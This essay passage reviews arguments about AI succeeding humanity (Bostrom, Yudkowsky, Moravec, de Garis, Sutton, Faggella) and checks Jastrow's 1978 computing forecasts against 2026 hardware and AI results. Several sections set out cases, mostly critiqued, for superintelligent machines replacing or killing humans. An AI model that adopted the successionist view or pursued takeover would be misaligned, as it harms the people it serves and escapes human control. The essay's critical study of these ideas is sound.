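In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than four quadrillion of them after a year, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep them above subsistence. They would have no time or resources to spare for music or games. Such activities may have lasted among humans partly as displays of fitness, like the peacock's tail, but minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could certify their abilities with fewer resources than such displays require.

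The first scenario is possible only if a capable system can do without consciousness. If anything that plans and learns as well as a person must also have experiences, competition can't select the experiences away. Nobody knows whether that is so. Bostrom conceded that minds of roughly human size might turn out to be the most efficient. He argued only that we have no good grounds to be confident of a better outcome than these two, without predicting either.

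A simpler and stronger objection to Jastrow is that being fitter doesn't mean deserving to win. Bostrom wrote that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory wouldn't be a good thing. Jastrow ignores this distinction in his comparison with the mammals and the dinosaurs.

Moravec's appeal to competition between nations and firms, in place of Jastrow's evolutionary trend, gives no better reason to expect a successor worth having. Fierce competition makes it more likely that machines will displace people, but it also leaves everyone with less say over what the machines are like. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a highest decision-making power without rivals, could protect conscious and playful minds from more efficient competitors, for example by taxing outsourcing. But a power able to do that could probably also stop succession altogether.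 So anyone who says that nobody can stop succession is also ruling out the main way to make sure it goes well.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, but in the 1990s he was close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Unlike Jastrow, he had an argument that superintelligence would be good.

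In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) reasoned that most goals serve some further goal, and that a mind which questions all its goals will look for one that justifies itself. He thought this goal would be the same for every mind that looked for it, so superintelligences, which he called Powers, would find it and be ethical. If human lives have objective meaning, he argued, the Powers would know. If human lives have none, he didn't care whether they ground us up "for spare atoms".

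A year later, as he recalled in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he tried to show that building a superintelligence was right whether or not life has meaning. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and let V be the value of an action if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so the action's expected value is p × V + (1 − p) × 0, or pV. The best action is then the same for any p above zero. Since humans had failed for thousands of years to discover what the meaning is, he concluded that we should build something clever enough to find out. He later noticed that the argument works equally well if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero. He had also unknowingly assumed that whatever logic could compel any mind to act must be what people mean by "right". The orthogonality thesis gives reason to doubt that such logic exists.

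Another of his early reasons was more intuitive. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he described concluding that superintelligence must bring "supermorality", because he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics and nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee example shows that ethics requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough.

By 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that they would spare us. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written that year, he asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". Jastrow might have asked the same, though he never dwelt on the deaths. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a *Wired* article, quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky gave his first allegiance to "the Singularity, not humanity". By 2001 he had also written a long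 treatise on how to make an AI friendly. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the real break came in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 plans for an AI and realized that, so far as they were coherent, carrying them out would have killed him and everyone else.

Yudkowsky set out his new view in *Value is Fragile* in 2009, arguing that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He said he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, so his view differs from the chauvinism that Jastrow mocked. But he doubted that we would get such a galaxy if we stopped using human values to guide the future. A mind with every human value except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might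 want the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything.

The argument works only if values combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. If a good future were the sum of ten equally important things, losing one would remove a tenth of it, whereas if it were their product, losing one would leave nothing. Yudkowsky didn't use this comparison, and claimed only that some losses are fatal. His argument also depends on the premise that nothing would bring a lost value back. To the objection that boredom might be useful enough for any intelligent agent to have it, he replied that most agents would explore only as much as improved their results and then repeat the best option they had found.

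This argument may prove too much. People's values differ too, and if small differences ruin the outcome under strong enough optimization, each of us should expect almost any other person's ideal future to be nearly worthless. Most people don't believe that. Either human values are more alike than they look, or value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thought, at least where many agents share power and have to compromise.

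In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that developers can't precisely choose the goals that modern AI systems acquire in training. They concluded that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would have strange goals and would kill everyone in pursuing them, even if it didn't hate us. They called for an international halt. Their prediction depends on someone building a superintelligence, so they reject the claim that nobody can stop succession as firmly as the claim that it would be good.

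### The case for succession

The phrase "worthy successor" is at least three decades old. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He also partly answered the fear that machine successors would leave a world without consciousness. He expected robots to simulate themselves and their surroundings slightly ahead of real time, so that they could foresee mistakes and change course, and he called this "a kind of consciousness". If he was right, competent machines would be conscious because planning requires it. But a program's ability to compare predicted outcomes doesn't establish that it feels anything, so his answer largely assumes that this kind of planning involves feeling.

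The New Atlantis essay questions whether we can judge a machine world. The lemur-like ancestor of humans could not have imagined a good human life, and we probably have more in common with that ancestor than our machine descendants would have with us. If we praise their world, we are therefore only projecting our own wishes onto it. By the same reasoning, we couldn't call their world worse than ours either. But if we can't tell whether exchanging our world for theirs would be good, we have no reason to do it when it can't be undone.

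Hugo de Garis, who led a group building "artificial brains" at Utah State University, expected people to go to war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who don't. For Cosmists, building artilects is almost a religion, and stopping at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy". Terrans reply that nobody can be certain how artilects would treat us, and that they might care as little about us as we do about the mosquitoes we swat. De Garis felt both awe and terror at the prospect, but continued his research. He wrote that the rise of such machines "seems unstoppable", but also that a mass political movement might block it. People would have little reason to fight over it if they thought it truly unstoppable. The Cosmists' case also depends on artilects being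 "the next higher form of evolution", which assumes the view of evolution as a ladder that Jastrow's reviewer had attacked.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, gave a more careful argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four premises: no single authority or shared view governs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, by machines or by augmented humans, is inevitable. The last premise is doubtful because the cleverest people seldom hold the most power, though a much wider gap in ability might matter more. The first premise describes today's politics, which could change.

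None of these steps makes succession good. To support that claim, Sutton suggested that we could think of the machines as our offspring and be proud of them. But parents are proud of their children partly because of how they turn out. Machines would need another source for the capacity for feeling and sympathy that human children get from their biology, and they may not get it at all.

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research and media company, would welcome only what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. He requires that it be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, and he has argued for international coordination instead of an AI race. His position is much stronger than Jastrow's because he accepts that intelligence alone is not enough. In 2026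 Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reported on an invitation-only symposium about creating a worthy successor. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, rejected the premise and wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Vox called for "a new humanism" to oppose the successionists.

Meeting Faggella's conditions would not be enough to justify a successor replacing people. If conscious, flourishing machines would be a good thing, that is a reason to create some, but not to replace anyone. A successionist also has to argue either that the machines would use the Earth or the stars so much better that the gain would outweigh what existing people would lose, or that sharing is impossible. Jastrow never had to make that argument, because he expected a peaceful change and left the fate of humans vague.

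### A curious machine that feels nothing

Suppose a machine that has no experiences has taken humanity's place. It explores the galaxy, proves theorems and designs ever better instruments because it has a built-in drive to find things out.

Jastrow would probably have welcomed this machine. It has the curiosity he hoped for, and in *Time* he was ready to treat a computer as a living thing once nobody could tell the imitation from the original. But he also said in the *Penthouse* interview that the successors would have pleasures, and this machine has none. He offered no way to tell whether a machine enjoys its discoveries.

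Bostrom's 2004 paper implies that the machine's world is worthless, however impressive it looks from outside, because nobody in it can be better or worse off. He might approve of the same machine if it worked alongside conscious beings, since he thought robots without feelings could add to the resources those beings have.

Yudkowsky described almost this case in *Value is Fragile*, a mind that makes genuine discoveries but is not conscious and so cannot enjoy them. He didn't know whether such a mind is possible, but thought that a universe without a witness "might as well not be". *In Praise of Boredom* lists consciousness, sympathy and boredom as the three most important human qualities, so a conscious machine would still not satisfy him if it cared about nobody else.

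A successionist who requires consciousness, as Faggella does, would also reject the machine, but might accept one that had experiences and kept creating new kinds of value. This position is the hardest of the four to apply, because someone would have to establish that the machine was conscious. A machine that has learned to talk from human writing can describe wonder and joy whether or not it feels them, and there is no agreed test for whether it does. If people hand over control to a machine they wrongly believe is conscious, there may be nobody left to discover the mistake.

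## Jastrow's forecasts checked against events

Nobody can yet check whether silicon successors would enjoy their discoveries, but Jastrow also made forecasts with dates, and all but one of those dates have passed. The forecast about machines comparable to a new Ph.D. comes from the *Penthouse* interview, and the others come from the *Time* essay.

| Forecast | Date due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
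| People will see the computer as an emergent form of life | About 1993 | No general change of view by then, or by 2026 | Wrong |
| Computers built from bubble memories and Josephson junctions will be on the market | 1980s | Bubble memories sold in small numbers; IBM gave up its Josephson computer in 1983 | Wrong |
| Silicon will begin to match the brain in compactness and reasoning power | 1990s | A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997; strong general reasoning came in the 2020s; the brain still uses far less power | Right direction, wrong date |
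| Machines like a new Ph.D., "very strong, very narrow", will work with human managers | 2000 | Nothing like it in 2000; a fair description of part of what AI does in 2026 | Right direction, about 25 years early |
| Extraterrestrials will reply to our television broadcasts | 1993 to 1998 | No reply | Wrong |
| A new species will surpass humanity | In about a million years | None yet | Not yet testable |

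Jastrow was right that computers would be made of silicon, but wrong that the next generation would use bubble memories and Josephson junctions. Ordinary silicon chips beat both. A bubble memory stores data as tiny magnetized spots in a film, usually of garnet, and a Josephson junction is a very fast switch made of superconducting metal, which has to be kept extremely cold. Neither is a silicon device, so if they had replaced silicon chips, the successor Jastrow predicted might not have been made of silicon at all.

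The extraterrestrial forecast was too early even on his own assumptions. Jastrow wrote that broadcasts of *I Love Lucy* had already passed about 50 stars like the sun. The show began in 1951, so by 1978 the signal had traveled 27 light-years. A reply has to travel back, so to arrive by 1998 it would have had to come from within 23½ light-years. If the 50 stars are evenly spread, only about 33 of them are that close, and all 33 would have needed inhabitants who were watching and answered at once for every reply to arrive in time. The silence since then is weak evidence about life in the universe, because even now a reply could have reached us only from within about 37 light-years.

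### Computers grew faster than he expected

In the *Penthouse* interview that Afflictor reprints, Jastrow said computer power grew tenfold every seven years, instead of the eight he gave in *Time*. If power grows tenfold every T years, it grows by a factor of 10^(t/T) in t years and doubles every T × log₁₀2 years. At the *Time* rate, it doubles about every 2.4 years. Over the 48 years from 1978 to 2026, the *Time* rate gives a gain of 10^(48/8), or one million, and the *Penthouse* rate gives 10^(48/7), or about 7.2 million. Shortening the assumed period by one year therefore makes the result about seven times larger.

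Supercomputers provide a rough test. The Cray-1 was the fastest in the world from 1976 to 1982, according to HPE's *A supercomputing journey inspired by curiosity*. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado received one in 1977 for $8.86 million, and NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* lists its peak speed as 160 million arithmetic operations a second and its power consumption as 115 kilowatts. Half a century after the first Cray-1, the fastest is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists its peak speed as 2.74 billion billion operations a second and its power consumption as 42,220 kilowatts. LineShine kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

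| Measure | Gain from 1976 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every eight years (*Time*) | 1.8 million |
| Tenfold every seven years (*Penthouse*) | 14 million |
| Peak speed of the fastest supercomputer | 17 billion |
| Peak speed per watt | 47 million |

Jastrow underestimated the hardware by a factor of nearly 10,000 on the *Time* rate and about 1,200 on the *Penthouse* rate. Speed actually grew tenfold every 4.9 years, very close to the five years Moravec had assumed for the falling cost of computing. Part of the gain came from building bigger machines, since LineShine draws 367 times as much power as the Cray-1. Speed per watt grew tenfold every six and a half years, so on that measure Jastrow's faster rate was nearly right.

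The ranking probably understates what the industry can now do. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November list were new, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connected this with AI data centers, which are taking up the new hardware. AI programs can also use less precise arithmetic than the ranking requires, and LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast on a test that allows it.

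Matching the brain's compactness is harder. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 100 trillion instructions a second. If we crudely count one arithmetic operation as one instruction, a machine as efficient as LineShine would need about 1,500 watts to match it, while Jastrow estimated that the brain uses 25 watts. On these figures, silicon is still about sixty times less efficient than the brain, a quarter of a century after Jastrow expected the two to begin to match. Less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap.

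### Why the reasoning came late

Computers grew much faster than Jastrow expected but did not match human reasoning by the 1990s, partly because his date was too early for his own figures. At tenfold every eight years, computers would have gained a factor of about 560 between 1978 and 2000. The figures in his 1977 article implied a ten-thousandfold gap between computers and the brain, which would have taken until about 2009 to close. With Moravec's larger estimate of the brain's computing power, the same growth rate starting from the Cray-1 gives 2022.

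At the average rate their speed was growing, the fastest supercomputers would have reached 100 trillion operations a second around 2004, much sooner than forecast. No machine of that time could write a competent essay on an unfamiliar subject, let alone do research.

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec still blamed a shortage of computing power. He pointed out that robot researchers' computers had stayed at about a million instructions a second through the 1970s and 1980s, while their price fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand and their size from a roomful to something one could hold. Their speed rose only in the 1990s, nearly a thousandfold. He estimated that a typical personal computer was then about as capable as an insect's nervous system, and at least a million times too weak to perform like a human brain.

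This explains why robots were so poor in 1985. It doesn't explain why, twenty years later, the owners of the largest machines had no reasoning program to run on them, even though those machines had enough power by Moravec's estimate. The owners lacked a way to teach such a program, a step Jastrow had left to his programmer-tutors.

The methods that did work need enormous numbers of examples. A checkers program can generate its own by playing itself repeatedly, because the rules determine who won. No similar rule determines whether an explanation is good or a plan is sensible. Developers of language models addressed this by training them to predict the next word in human-written text, which supplies the correct answer for each prediction. Later training rewards the models for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. In 1978 there was no internet full of text to learn from,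 and the learning methods were primitive.

Estimates of the brain's power also left out the computation needed for this training, and covered only what it takes to run a mind that already exists. If training a model would occupy LineShine for 100 days at its peak speed, a machine that performed 100 trillion operations a second would need about 7,500 years for the same job. So Moravec was partly right, because even a researcher in 2004 with the right method and data could not have trained such a model. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to slow machines and how much to missing methods, because researchers could not easily find out which methods worked on a large scale until they had machines large enough to try them.

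### The checkers champion

Jastrow also overestimated what the programs of his day could do. He wrote in his essay that the best computers of 1978 could already follow an argument, write pleasing poetry and hold "somewhat distracted conversations" with people who did not realize they were talking to a machine. The last claim sounds like a description of ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA did fool some people for a while, but it worked largely by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions, so it could seem much closer to understanding than it was.

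His main example was Samuel's checkers program and its win over a champion supposedly unbeaten by humans for eight years. The program did learn. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* describes how it improved with practice by recording the positions it met and whether they led to a win or a loss, then using these records in later decisions. Samuel called the process "machine learning", a term still in use.

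The weak part of the story is the claim that the program beat a champion. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account of the match by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who led the development of Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, lost one game to Samuel's program in 1962. He did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, although IBM's *Research News* called him a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". No recognized master had ever won that title. Nealey had not played in the leading tournaments, and seems to have made his name by beating local players.

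The game was not very good either. Schaeffer analyzed it with Chinook and found that the position was a draw until Nealey, on his sixteenth move, gave up the last piece guarding his back row. Samuel's program later made a bad mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance and lost. He nevertheless praised the program's endgame, and wrote that he had met no such competition from a human "since 1954, when I lost my last game". That was eight years before the 1962 game, so Jastrow's figure very likely came, directly or indirectly, from this remark, which was Nealey's own account of his record.

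Nealey and the program played six more games by mail the following year, and Nealey won one and drew the other five. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, four against each. Jastrow left out these results when he wrote his essay twelve years later.

Others in the same period went further than Jastrow. Schaeffer collected claims that computers were already unbeatable at checkers, including one in *Horizon* magazine in February 1978. The myth led researchers to largely ignore checkers for more than 25 years. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why his grant application had failed, the official answered, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

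Chinook won the man-machine world title in checkers in 1994, so computers did come to outplay the best people, about three decades after the match that supposedly showed they could. Jastrow's larger forecasts went wrong in much the same way. If a machine of 1962 could already beat a true champion by learning from experience, it was reasonable to suppose that the remaining problem was mostly size and that a few more generations of hardware would solve it.

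### The new Ph.D., in 2026

In the *Penthouse* interview, Jastrow predicted that the machines of 2000 would have great "brute reasoning strength" but no human wisdom, and would work with managers who supplied the intuition. Deep Blue had plenty of brute strength by then, but it could only play chess. The forecast failed as written. A more interesting question is how well it describes the AI of late 2026.

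In one respect it is too modest, since new Ph.D.s do not usually settle the most famous open problems in their field. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) opens with examples of recent AI achievements, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Computer checking confirms that every step of a proof follows from the ones before, so a machine cannot pass it just by sounding clever.

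Ordinary research work gives a more mixed picture. On November 18, 2026, the company OpenAI published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how much coding agents, AI programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer, speed up its own research. The main figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Task, by the time a person would need or by type | March 2026 | October 2026 |
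|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | – | 25% |

The percentages are OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished without human help. Success doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Two days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in a report from the independent evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The October figures may therefore soon be out of date. But they show that, without human help, agents still left more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unfinished, and OpenAI described humans as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen,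 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That is fairly close to the partnership between machines and managers that Jastrow described.

"Very narrow" is the part that fits worst. Unlike a new Ph.D., who knows one subject deeply, the best AI models of 2026 are strong in many. But they occasionally fail at something a child could do, whereas a new Ph.D. can be trusted with simple things outside the subject. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

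The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. But it does show that a model that can answer a question will not always do so, which matters a great deal for unsupervised work. If a job has twenty steps and a machine gets each one right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the whole job without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. An agent will do better if it catches its own errors, and otherwise it will need supervision.

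However, the manager does not quite supply the intuition that Jastrow imagined. A system that finds a proof that had eluded mathematicians since the nineteenth century seems to have some mathematical intuition of its own. Its lapses are often in seeing, which has proved harder to build reliably than Jastrow's "brute reasoning". Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on the Google test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Moravec had offered a possible explanation in 1999. The parts of the brain that recognize things and find the way around were refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas calculation never mattered for survival, so people see effortlessly and do arithmetic badly.

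### Capable, but alive?

Despite this progress, Jastrow's forecast that people would see the computer as a form of life by about 1993 was wrong. It is also hard to say what would have made it right. In *Time*, he put the change fifteen years off, but in the *Penthouse* interview of the same year he said that computers were already "a newly emerging form of life", because they react to stimuli, think, reason and learn by experience. Most of these are abilities, and the AI of 2026 does all of these things far better than any machine of 1978. Yet most people don't regard it as alive, so they evidently mean something else by the word.

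They may mean partly that living things maintain and reproduce themselves. Jastrow admitted that computers depended on people for both. Computers mostly still do, although the division of labor is less clear than it was in 1978. OpenAI's agents now monitor the training runs that produce new models and write some of the code. They don't build the chips or the power stations, and a model that helped to train its successor would still need people to keep it supplied with electricity.
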